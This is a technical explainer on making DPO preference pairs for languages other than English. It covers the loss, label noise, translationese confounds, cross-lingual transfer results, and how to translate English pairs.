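# Building preference pairs for DPO in languages other than English

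## What DPO learns from a pair, and why pairs are scarce outside English

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers, usually once the model can already follow instructions. Each comparison is a *preference pair*, made up of a prompt and two answers, the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first fit a separate model to people's preferences and then train the language model to score highly on it.

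Public collections of such pairs are mostly in English. Anyone who wants to train a model this way in Danish, Thai or Swahili generally has to make the pairs, for instance by translating English ones or by having a machine rank answers in that language. Each method introduces its own errors, and how much an error matters depends on how the DPO loss uses a pair.

### The loss and the implicit reward

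Training involves two copies of one model. The *policy* is the copy whose weights change. The *reference model* is a frozen copy, against which the loss measures every change. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

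Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same text. The *implicit reward* $\hat r$ is the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, scaled by the constant $\beta$. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The margin is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a predicted probability that the chosen answer is better.

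*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) uses $\beta = 0.1$ to train two multilingual models. Before any training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 4 relative to the reference model and lowers the rejected answer's by 6, the chosen answer becomes about 55 times as likely as before and the rejected answer about one four-hundredth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are then 0.4 and −0.6, the margin is 1.0, $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the labels were swapped and nothing else changed, the margin would be −1.0 and the loss about 1.31.

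A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the same change in log-probability, so the policy can reach a given margin while staying closer to the reference model. For a margin of 1.0, the changes in log-probability for the chosen and rejected responses must differ by 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by 2 when $\beta$ is 0.5.

Swapping the labels also changes the size of the pair's gradient. The update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a weight proportional to $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which is 0.27 for the correctly labelled pair and 0.73 for the swapped one. A mislabelled pair that contradicts what the policy has already learned therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of the same pair labelled correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting, but it also concentrates training on pairs where the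 policy's ranking contradicts the label, and in a noisy set many of those pairs are mislabelled.

Why can a ratio of probabilities stand in for a reward at all? Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the policy that earns a high reward $r(x,y)$ while paying a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. The best such policy has the form

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

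where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons from 1952, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and since both answers belong to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels.

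Preference pairs fix rewards only up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt, and a Spanish prompt and its English original are two different prompts. A score gap is therefore meaningful between two Spanish answers to one Spanish prompt, but not necessarily between a Spanish answer and an English answer to the same question. Zhang and colleagues build their approach on this, since an automatic scorer that is miscalibrated between languages can still produce usable pairs if it ranks answers consistently within each language.

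### The extra likelihood term

The margin in the example would still be 1.0 if the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 2 and the rejected answer's by 12. The plain loss does not distinguish the two cases, although in the second the policy has become less likely to write the answer it was supposed to prefer. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, observed just this drift when they trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on school mathematics problems. Their remedy adds a second term, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen answer divided by its length in tokens:

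$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

With the term, the chosen answers' log-probability rose during training, and accuracy on the GSM8K test set reached 73.1% after one round, against 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone reached 65.2%, but it made both the chosen and rejected answers more probable. These results are for English, on a model that is now old. But in *AIPO* (2024), a variant of DPO improved the model even while both log-probabilities fell, and the paper added the likelihood term as a precaution against instability. Recipes still include the term. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the combined loss beat plain DPO in its setting, and two of the multilingual methods below use it.

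Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. At the start of training, the DPO term pushes up the chosen answer's log-probability with strength 0.05, and the likelihood term does so with strength 0.005, a tenth as much. The DPO term weakens as the margin grows, while the likelihood term keeps its strength. They are equal at a margin of about 2.9, and beyond that the likelihood term is the stronger of the two.

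This may be a problem for translated data. Zhang and colleagues argue that a loss which depends only on the order of two answers tolerates translation noise, because the noise tends to affect both, while a loss that trains the model to reproduce a particular text does not. When they fine-tuned EuroLLM-9B on translated answers in all seven of their languages at once, its benchmark scores fell by 3.8 to 9.9 points. When they fine-tuned it on its own highest-scoring answers instead, the worst fall was 2.7 points and Italian rose by 5.0, so much of the damage seems to come from using translated text. The likelihood term is a weaker form of the same fine-tuning. If the chosen answers are translations, it trains the policy to write like a translation, so a smaller $\alpha$ would be sensible to try.

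### Two decisions behind every pair

Whoever builds pairs has to settle where the two answers come from and what decides their order.

Answers are *on-policy* if the developer samples them from the model in training, and *off-policy* if they come from another source, such as a different model, a human writer, or a translated English dataset. The original DPO recipe samples both answers from the reference model. Intuitively, this helps because the model's own samples contain its actual mistakes, whereas lowering the probability of text it would hardly ever write does little to change its output. As training moves the policy away from the reference model, those samples become less representative of what the policy writes, so some developers collect new pairs in rounds, and others sample during training itself. The second approach is online DPO, which *Understanding Negative Learning in Large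 Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes as generating new pairs from the current policy and ordering them with a reward model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the difference by training EuroLLM-9B on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, aya-3B, and keeping the rest of their procedure fixed. They conclude that the gains need on-policy data. Their results support this, but not decisively. Averaged over seven languages, the multilingual run gained about 0.4 points with EuroLLM-9B's own answers and 0.2 with aya-3B's, but in Danish aya-3B's answers did better (1.7 points against 1.1). Aya-3B is also a third of the size of EuroLLM-9B, so the comparison changes the quality of the answers as well as their source. On-policy answers are a reasonable default, but off-policy answers may still be useful to a developer who has nothing else.

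People or machines can decide the order of the answers in a pair. A *reward model* is a separate model, trained on preferences, that gives an answer a numerical score. Developers usually fit it with the same Bradley–Terry formula, using an explicit score in place of the log-ratio. A *judge model* is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers. Some methods use neither model and instead apply a rule, such as "the answer that began in English wins".

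### Label noise and confounds

Two different things can go wrong with a finished set of pairs, and it pays to keep them apart because the remedies differ.

*Label noise* means pairs whose chosen answer is the worse one. Suppose an English prompt asks for a word that rhymes with "house", and the chosen answer is "mouse" and the rejected answer is "dough". In Spanish translation, the prompt asks for a rhyme with *casa*, the chosen answer is *ratón*, and the rejected answer is *masa*, so only the rejected answer rhymes. Scattered errors like this weaken the training signal because they cancel out correct pairs, and they reverse the signal if they outnumber the correct pairs.

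*Pair accuracy*, the share of pairs whose order an independent judge confirms, is a rough measure of the problem. *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving* (Yang, Wu et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to check 100 of its automatically built pairs per language. GPT-4 confirmed the order of 79% in Japanese and 57% in Spanish. A sample of 100 leaves an uncertainty of nearly ten points either way, so the Spanish figure is hard to distinguish from chance.

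A *confound* is a feature other than quality that regularly separates chosen from rejected answers. A set of pairs can have one even if every label is correct. The loss depends only on the probabilities of whole texts, so the policy can lower it by adopting any feature that chosen answers share and rejected answers lack. The best-known confound is length. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, trained a model in five languages with and without a length penalty in the score that ranked the answers. Without the penalty, the model's answers were 22% longer. A developer looking only at the plain win rate in automatic comparisons would have left the penalty out, because the model won more often without it (23.1% against 21.9%). Once the comparison corrected for length, the model won less often without the penalty (14.3%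 against 16.5%).

Outside English, the characteristic confound is *translationese*, wording and structure that mark a text as translated. Suppose every chosen answer in a German set is translated from English and every rejected answer is the model's own German. The labels are right because the chosen answers are more accurate. But those answers also repeatedly use *am Ende des Tages*, a literal translation of "at the end of the day", where a German writer would more naturally use *letztlich*. Training on this set makes the model more accurate, but also makes its German more like English. Yang and colleagues (2024) use pairs of this kind. They acknowledge that translated answers may carry artifacts, but argue, citing earlier work, that translation by a language model leaves fewer of them than older systems did.

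An *off-language answer* is one in a language the prompt did not call for, such as correct instructions in English when a user asks in Japanese how to renew a passport. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave off-language answers to 28% of mathematics problems translated into Japanese and 34% of those translated into Chinese, while Qwen2-7B-Instruct seldom did so. Off-language answers can produce either fault. If replies are scored only on content and the English one ranks first, the pair is mislabelled. If the English reply is always rejected, the labels are right, but much of what the model learns is to stay in the user's language. That seems to have happened in this study. After one round of training, which included no Japanese, Llama gave fewer off-language answers in Japanese, and pair accuracy in Japanese dropped sharply. Staying in the user's language is worth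 learning, but once the model has learned it, such pairs teach it little more.

### Why English has the pairs

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a large English set built from 63,967 instructions in six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each instruction, giving 255,864 answers. GPT-4 scored the four answers to each instruction together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written criteria for each mark and giving a reason for each score. This produced 340,025 pairs. The largest human-labelled set in the paper's comparison, Anthropic's helpfulness data, had 118,263, and the others had between about 17,000 and 93,000.

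They also tried to limit confounds by picking models of different sizes and training data within each family, so that one family's style would appear in both good and bad answers. The labels still only approximate human preferences. A reward model trained on these scores alone picked the answer people had preferred 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets.

The recipe needs a large stock of real prompts, a range of models that answer competently, and a judge that can tell their answers apart. In 2023 English had all three, but few other languages did. GPT-4 gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers an average of 9.60 out of 10 in English and 4.69 in German, according to Yang and colleagues (2024). (The newer GPT-4o gave the German answers 6.40, which is a reason for caution when comparing one judge's scores across languages.) Paying people to write and compare answers avoids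 the models' weaknesses, but Yang and colleagues (2025) note that such annotation is expensive and scarce, especially in low-resource languages.

Raw counts can overstate the supply of preference pairs outside English. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) lists 42,000 preference comparisons per language in Okapi, a multilingual collection from 2023, but Okapi's creators obtained them by translating from English. Pairs that originate in the language, with prompts its speakers would ask, are much rarer. Better models have since eased part of the problem. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues could sample 1.28 million answers per language from models built for multilingual use, but their prompts were translations and their scorer had learned its preferences from English.

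Every practical method therefore takes something from English or pays for work in the target language. The simplest is to translate an entire English preference set and keep the original labels. In *MAPO* (2024), the model samples its own reasoning in the target language, and a translation model ranks the samples by how well they agree with the English reasoning. Yang and colleagues (2024) have the model translate its own English answer, then label the translation as chosen and the model's direct answer in the target language as rejected. Yang and colleagues (2025) also sample answers in the target language, but rank them by the implicit reward of a model already trained with DPO on English pairs. Zhang and colleagues rank answers with a separate reward model, and a judge model can also do this. Native speakers can write the answers, choose between them, or both, which costs the most per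 pair and relies least on English.

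## Choosing the prompts and the languages

DPO on English pairs also changes how a multilingual model behaves in its other languages, sometimes enough that a developer doesn't need to build pairs in a new language. Whether English pairs are enough depends mostly on what the developer wants the model to learn.

### How far English pairs carry over

English preference pairs have worked well for reducing toxic text across languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) ran DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a harmless continuation as the chosen text and a toxic one as the rejected text. They then gave the trained models prompts meant to elicit toxic text in 17 languages, sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt, and scored them with an automatic classifier. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters,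 the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Larger models improved less. Llama-3-8B, for example, went from 64.2% to 20.1%. The researchers think this smaller drop is very likely due to their training under 2% of its parameters.

DPO on English pairs can make a model less toxic in other languages, such as Spanish, because it suppresses neurons that the languages share. Li and colleagues traced toxic output in mGPT to 36 of its 196,608 feed-forward neurons, some of which promoted words of similar meaning in several languages at once. English DPO damped these 36 neurons, and damping them by hand cut average toxicity across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

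Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, and most in relatives of English such as Dutch and Spanish. A simple test predicted much of the difference. It uses 200 sentences that exist in both English and the other language, and measures how often the model's internal representation of a sentence is closest to that of its translation. Languages with higher retrieval accuracy on this test tended to have larger drops in toxicity (r = 0.73). The test needs no training, so it is a quick first check on a new language, though the study tried it only on toxicity.

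### From one language to 23

Helpfulness is harder to transfer because the model has to do something well in the target language, not just avoid something. Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) measured this transfer in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They used Aya 23 8B, which was built for 23 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese, and had not yet had any preference training.

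"RLHF Can Speak Many Languages" took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chatbot conversations, and translated them into 22 other languages with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model. Each prompt got two answers. Cohere's Command, which works mainly in English, answered in English, and its answer was translated into the target language. Command R+, which Cohere trained for multilingual use, answered directly in the target language. A Cohere reward model scored both answers to determine which was chosen and which was rejected.

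In Dang and colleagues' preference pairs, the translated answer lost 91% of the time. They intended this, to steer the trained model away from translationese. But the translated answers also came from a model with weaker multilingual skills than Command R+, which wrote the others, so the trained model may have learned to write like Command R+ as much as to avoid translated wording. Anyone copying the recipe would also need to check the licences, because Cohere's terms forbid training on its models' output and the team needed a special exception.

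They trained on four mixtures and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each resulting model with the original Aya model on 200 prompts per language. Because the judge could declare a tie, the table gives the lead for DPO, which is the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Languages in training | Prompts per language | Lead in English | Lead over all 23 | Lead over the 22 besides English |
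|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 50,000 | 18.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Five | 10,000 | 22.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| All 23 | about 2,200 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| All 23, more data | 10,000 | 26.5 | 11.2 | 10.5 |

Training on English pairs alone barely improved results in the other languages. The lead there was 2.0 points, and its standard error would be about 1.4 points even if all 4,400 comparisons were independent, which they are not because the same 200 prompts recur in every language. Spreading the same 50,000 prompts over all 23 languages raised the lead outside English to 10.0 points. Using more than four times as much data added only another half a point.

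The results for the five-language mixture (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese) are harder to interpret. Its four non-English languages each had 10,000 prompts of their own, yet they ended up about 4 points ahead, hardly better than the 18 languages left out of the mixture (3.8 points). Four languages with 200 test prompts each are too few to be conclusive, but the result is evidence against the idea that a language gains in proportion to its own pairs.

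The study's best-known figure, a 54.4% win rate, comes from RLOO, a reinforcement learning method in which the reward model scores new answers from the policy during training. DPO's best win rate was 50.2%. Transfer was also much stronger with RLOO, where training on five languages put the model 19.4 points ahead in the 18 others.

Aya 23 8B is now an old model, and outsiders cannot rerun the comparison on the original pairs because, according to *CAPO* (2025), the team never released them. Much of the later evidence comes from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards an answer for scoring above the average of a group of samples. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) started with English training and added translations of the same 1,000 mathematics problems, one language at a time. The first added language helped most, and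 further languages brought smaller gains. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models separately in eleven languages and found that much of the improvement carried over to other languages, but that English was often not the best language to train in. Swahili and Telugu gained more from data in their own languages.

Recent DPO results show a smaller advantage for in-language pairs than those from 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that in-language pairs beat English ones in four of six European languages, but by less than half a point in three of those four. They used EuroLLM-9B, a model built for European languages, which may be why English pairs did so well.

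A developer who can build pairs in only a few languages should probably pick ones that differ in grammar and script. In *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, training in either Korean or Hindi, which share a word order, raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Training in either Chinese or Korean, which are closer culturally, raised the score in the other little or not at all.

### What English pairs leave out

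An English preference pair can teach a model to prefer a direct answer to a rambling one, but not which of two German phrasings a German would use. This matters because models trained mostly on English are already less reliable at judging phrasing in other languages. *I play of the cello* (2026) tested whether models assign higher probability to native constructions than to ones carried over from another language, like the one its title imitates. English-centric models generally did, but much less consistently in German, Swedish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese than in English.

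English DPO may even make the problem worse. In the toxicity study, the perplexity of mGPT's continuations (how poorly a separate model predicts them, so lower is better) rose from 18.7 to 23.7. Training in the target language seems to protect fluency, provided the model learns from its own text. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025), native speakers judged Norwegian output to be more fluent after on-policy training than after fine-tuning on machine-translated data.

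Teaching a model about a culture depends on what the prompts ask as well as how they are worded. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) built pairs from questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, with native speakers rating the answers, and compared them with translated pairs from UltraFeedback. On a test of cultural questions scored out of 10, averaged over four models in Arabic and Chinese, DPO on the translated pairs raised scores by 0.2 points, and DPO on the smaller cultural set raised them by 0.5. The two sets differ in topic and in who judged the answers as well as in where the prompts came from, and the test questions belong to the same collection as the cultural pairs, so the result does not show that native wording matters by itself. But translated questions about general topics will do little to help a developer who wants a model to know local customs, such as when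 to bring a gift in Osaka.

### Where the prompts come from

Translation remains the usual source of prompts because it is cheap and scales to any number of languages. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), for instance, used a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 UltraFeedback items, including their answers, into five languages.

Translation makes some prompts unusable. A prompt to correct the English sentence "She don't like coffee" becomes, in German, a prompt to correct *Sie mag keinen Kaffee*, which contains no mistake because the translator has already fixed it. Translation can also break code and data files. If the translator turns `for item in list` into `für Element in Liste`, the program no longer runs, and changing the field names in a data file breaks it too. Other prompts translate perfectly but are ones hardly anyone would ask, such as a question in Finnish about filing an American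 tax return. It makes sense to drop prompts about the English language, to replace code with placeholders before translating and restore it afterwards, and to adapt or drop prompts that assume life in an English-speaking country.

A language model can do much of the adapting. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) translated real English prompts into 12 languages, up to 10,000 for each, and had Gemma3-27B rewrite them. In one version, it only made the wording more natural. In a second, it also changed the content to suit the culture; for example, a German prompt about Thanksgiving food became one about Christmas in Germany. In a third, it made the tasks harder. Gemma3-27B also answered all the prompts, and the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each version.

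Natural wording alone helped on open-ended prompts, winning 57.7% of comparisons against a model trained on plain translations, but it hardly changed scores on knowledge and mathematics tests. Cultural adaptation raised the win rate to 65.7%, accuracy on exam questions from the target countries from 47.0% to 50.8%, and mathematics accuracy from 56.2% to 66.0%. Local references alone should not improve mathematics scores, so the extra rewriting probably improved the prompts in other ways too. The harder prompts also beat plain translation, but their answers were about twice as long, which gave the model more text to learn from.

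These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence for DPO. The open-ended test prompts were also translations, which Mora and colleagues note may favour models trained on translated prompts. Rewriting depends on the rewriting model's proficiency in the language, and in Basque and Welsh, the prompts rewritten to sound more natural led to worse mathematics scores than the plain translations.

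Prompts written by native speakers avoid translation errors, but they cost far more and aren't necessarily about local life. Aya's human-written collection has 14,210 Arabic examples, of which Guo and colleagues judged only 457 culturally relevant. To fill the gaps, they asked native speakers who had studied abroad to write new questions inspired by online posts about culture shock. The resulting 646 questions in three languages are useful for covering local customs but far too few for a general training set.

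A third option is to have a model generate prompts directly in the target language, perhaps from local news or web pages. This is about as cheap as translation and avoids English phrasing, but the prompts are limited by the model's knowledge and may present stereotypes as facts. Controlled comparisons with native prompts are hard to find. Developers may also already have suitable prompts. *Tower+* (2025) took some of its preference prompts from its own fine-tuning data, which covered more languages than UltraFeedback.

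A sensible mixture for most projects is mainly translated and culturally adapted prompts, plus a few hundred written originally in the target language on topics where local knowledge matters.

### When in-language pairs are worth building

The model should already write the language competently before you build preference pairs for it. Guo and colleagues compared ways to improve three models on Japanese cultural questions. Versions with further pretraining on Japanese text scored 1.1 to 3.1 points higher out of 10, and DPO on the cultural pairs then added only 0.1 to 0.4. If the model's Japanese is poor, the money is better spent on Japanese text than on pairs.

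If the model is competent and the aim is fluency or local knowledge, it needs in-language pairs, because English pairs do not contain what it has to learn. If the aim is general helpfulness or stopping some unwanted behaviour, it is better to train on English pairs first and measure the improvement in both English and the target language. A reasonable threshold, though no experiment has established one, is to build in-language pairs if the target language gains less than half as much as English. In the 2024 experiment the other languages gained about a ninth as much, so in-language pairs were clearly worthwhile. The test set has to be large enough to show the difference. With 500 prompts, a lead is still uncertain by about 8 points either way.

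One or two thousand prompts per language is a good starting point. Yang and colleagues found that their first 1,000 prompts raised the length-corrected win rate by 3.6 points and the next 4,000 raised it by only 1.8, while results in French got worse between 3,000 and 5,000 prompts.

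## Translating English preference pairs

A developer who has English pairs can translate the prompt and both answers into the target language and keep the English label. Nobody has to sample new answers or rank them, so this is usually the cheapest way to get pairs in a new language. It works only if the better answer in English is still better after translation.

*Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), an early multilingual collection, used translation without relying on that assumption. The researchers had ChatGPT translate 158,000 English instructions and their answers into 26 languages. For each language, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 52,000 of the translated instructions and answers, which then wrote four answers to each of 42,000 other instructions. ChatGPT translated each instruction and its four answers back into English. In the next turn of the same conversation,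 it ranked the English versions from 1 to 4 for correctness, coherence and naturalness, without ties.

The prompts in Okapi are translations, but a model wrote the answers directly in each target language, such as Danish or Telugu, and none of the labels come from an English preference set. Lai and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Later papers have used them for DPO, including *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, which takes 12,000 comparisons from each language.

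The weakness of this approach is that ChatGPT judged naturalness on its own English translations. If a Danish answer has its verb in the wrong place, ChatGPT may well translate it into correct English and then rank it as fluent. The rankings are therefore better evidence about an answer's content than about its Danish. The gains were also small. On a school science test where guessing would score about 25%, the BLOOM-based model averaged 30.0% after reinforcement learning, against 28.4% after supervised training on all 158,000 instructions. In the seven low-resource languages, it averaged 25.6% against 24.7%.

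### How to translate a pair

Start with English pairs whose answers differ clearly in quality. UltraFeedback's scores make this easy. Then drop the prompts that do not survive translation.

The same system should translate the prompt and both answers, preferably in one request, so that a technical term in the question has the same translation in the answers. Using a better translator for the chosen answers would create a confound, because the policy could learn to imitate that translator's style.

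The translation prompt from Okapi is a useful starting point. It tells ChatGPT to leave program code unchanged except for the comments, use exact terminology, and produce natural text with correct grammar. Asking for correct grammar makes sense for text that a model will imitate, but it is a mistake for rejected answers, because bad grammar may be why they were rejected. For preference pairs, the prompt should tell the translator to preserve factual errors, clumsy sentences and rambling.

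The next step is to run automatic checks for answers that are cut off, partly untranslated or missing numbers and code. After that, a native speaker can look at a sample of pairs without the labels and say which answer is better. Language models are poor substitutes for native speakers when judging wording. In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026), the models mostly preferred machine-translated Swedish sentences to human translations, even where the translationese was obvious.

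The pairs that pass keep their English labels. Since both answers are translations, translationese does not separate chosen from rejected, whereas it does when a developer pairs translated answers with the model's own. But the answers are still off-policy, and it is sensible to keep any likelihood term small.

### When the English label no longer holds

Translation can erase the difference that led to one reply being preferred over the other. In English, one reply may be tactful and the other blunt. Translating them into Korean requires choosing a level of formality for every sentence, and if the translator uses the same level throughout, the two replies may come out equally polite.

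A translator can also repair the rejected answer or damage the chosen one. Translation models tend to write grammatical sentences, so an answer rejected for bad grammar may no longer have that fault. Damage is likely if the prompt sets a formal constraint. Suppose the prompt asks for a haiku, and only the chosen answer has lines of five, seven and five syllables. A literal German translation will almost certainly break the pattern, and then neither answer will be a haiku of the kind the prompt asked for.

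Even an accurate translation can carry over a preference that readers in the target culture do not share. American raters might prefer an email to a new client that opens with "Hi Ken" over one that opens with a formal greeting and a surname. A Japanese reader would probably expect the formal opening, but the translated pair still marks that email as rejected.

Here is an invented pair in which a small quality gap disappears. The prompt asks how to boil an egg so the yolk stays soft, and the scores run from 1 to 5.

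| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| English answer | Boil it for six minutes, then put it in cold water. | You boils it six minute, then you puts it in cold water. |
| English score | 5 | 4 |
| Spanish translation | Hiérvelo seis minutos y luego ponlo en agua fría. | Lo hierves seis minutos y luego lo pones en agua fría. |
| Spanish score | 5 | 5 |

The translator has corrected the grammar of the rejected answer, and both Spanish answers are now fine. The only remaining difference is that the chosen answer uses the imperative and the rejected one uses the present tense, both of which are normal in spoken instructions. DPO on this pair trains the model to prefer the imperative, although no rater expressed that preference. At the start of training, the pair counts as much as any other because the loss does not use the English scores.

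Translation is less likely to reverse the order of a pair when the gap between its English scores is wide. Suppose translation shifts each answer's score by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point and independent of the other answer's shift. The order would then reverse in roughly 24% of pairs with a gap of half a point, 8% with a gap of one point, and 0.2% with a gap of two. Real errors are not independent. A term mistranslated in both answers cancels out, which makes reversals rarer, while a translator that systematically repairs bad answers makes them more common. Selecting only pairs with wide gaps also leaves the model with few examples of fine distinctions.

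### How often translation changes the order

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring this in *M-RewardBench*. They started from RewardBench's 2,985 human-checked English pairs and dropped about 4% of them, mainly coding tasks that translate badly and prompts tied to English spelling or grammar. They translated the rest into 23 languages with Google Translate. Native speakers then saw a sample of prompts, each with its two answers in random order, and chose the better one.

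| Language | Agreement with the English label before clean-up | After clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

Annotators disagreed with 13 to 20% of the labels in the first column. According to Gureja and colleagues, most of these disagreements came from annotators who preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal, in a part of the benchmark meant to reward refusing. An English speaker could make the same choice, so the column doesn't show how often translation reverses a label. The second column is probably too favourable, because the team discussed such cases with the annotators and updated labels before measuring again. Isolating the effect of translation would require bilingual annotators to judge each pair in both languages.

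The accuracy of reward models gives a second estimate. Translating the pairs lowered the average agreement with the English label among the ten best models in the study by 6.2 points for ordinary chat, but by only 2.3 points for reasoning. Translation doesn't make a wrong calculation right, but it can change the wording that may determine which of two chat answers is better.

Most of the drop in chat seems to come from the reward models rather than from pairs damaged in translation. One model built on Llama 3.1 8B lost 20.8 points on chat, while GPT-4 Turbo, judging the same translations, lost 1.6. GPT-4 Turbo's overall accuracy varied little between languages, from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. If translation had reversed the preference in many pairs in some languages, its accuracy there should have fallen much further.

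GPT-4 Turbo's largest drop was 3.6 points, on a set of deliberately difficult chat pairs. Suppose a judge is right about 85% of pairs in either language. If translation reverses the true order of 10% of them, the judge's agreement with the old labels falls by 7 points, so a 3.6-point drop would mean that about 5% were reversed. This estimate is rough, since it would be too high if the judge is weaker in the target language and too low if the judge overlooks awkward wording. RewardBench pairs also tend to have a clear winner, so translation could easily reverse a larger share of pairs in a random sample of UltraFeedback.

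Reward models were 1 to 3 points more accurate on Google's translations than on those from NLLB 3.3B, the open model that Dang and colleagues used to translate their prompts. Current language models may translate better than either, but a developer should still check a sample of the translations in each language.

Cultural preferences are harder to quantify. *Lost in Translation* (2026) compared language models' preferences on stereotype items before and after translation. The scores on translated items correlated only weakly with the English scores, and one preference that every model held strongly in English persisted in some languages but reversed in others. The study doesn't give an error rate for a DPO set, because it measured models' preferences about stereotypes rather than readers' preferences between answers, but it is a reason to be careful with pairs about social roles, manners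 or politics.

### Preferring the answer in the prompt's language

Some methods keep the English text after translation and use it in the comparison. *Cross-Lingual Optimization for Language Transfer in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) turns an English answer and its translation into two preference pairs. For a Swahili prompt, the Swahili answer is chosen and the English one rejected, and for the English version of the prompt, the labels are reversed.

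Write $x_t$ and $y_t$ for the prompt and answer in the target language, and $x_e$ and $y_e$ for the English originals. The loss of Cross-Lingual Optimization (CLO) is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLO}} = -\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x_t) - (1-\lambda)\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x_t,y_t)-\hat r(x_t,y_e)\big) + \log\sigma\big(\hat r(x_e,y_e)-\hat r(x_e,y_t)\big)\Big]$$

The $\lambda$ term, with $\lambda = 0.5$, is ordinary supervised training on the translated answer. The bracket contains two DPO terms, one for each prompt. Each DPO term compares two answers to the same prompt, so the comparison is valid even though the answers are in different languages.

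CLO needs no English preference labels because the two answers in each pair have the same content and CLO ranks them by language. Translation therefore cannot reverse a label unless it leaves the answer in the wrong language. It can still make the answer worse, and the supervised term then trains the model on that worse answer. Lee and colleagues did not measure this effect, though they found few major errors when they looked through the translations.

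The researchers used M2M100, an open translation model, to translate the 6,400 highest-ranked English answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. They trained five models separately for six languages, updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate the words of a text to one another. They then used GPT-4o to compare each trained model with one that had only supervised training on the same data.

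The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. Belebele is a multiple-choice reading test that counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so replying in the right language does not by itself raise a model's score.

| Target language | CLO's win rate over supervised training | Belebele, supervised | Belebele, CLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 70.4% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
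| German | 54.6% | 62.9% | 64.1% |
| Korean | 77.8% | 46.7% | 57.7% |
| Indonesian | 56.4% | 57.0% | 58.7% |
| Swahili | 83.0% | 42.0% | 42.6% |
| Yoruba | 64.0% | 29.6% | 29.8% |

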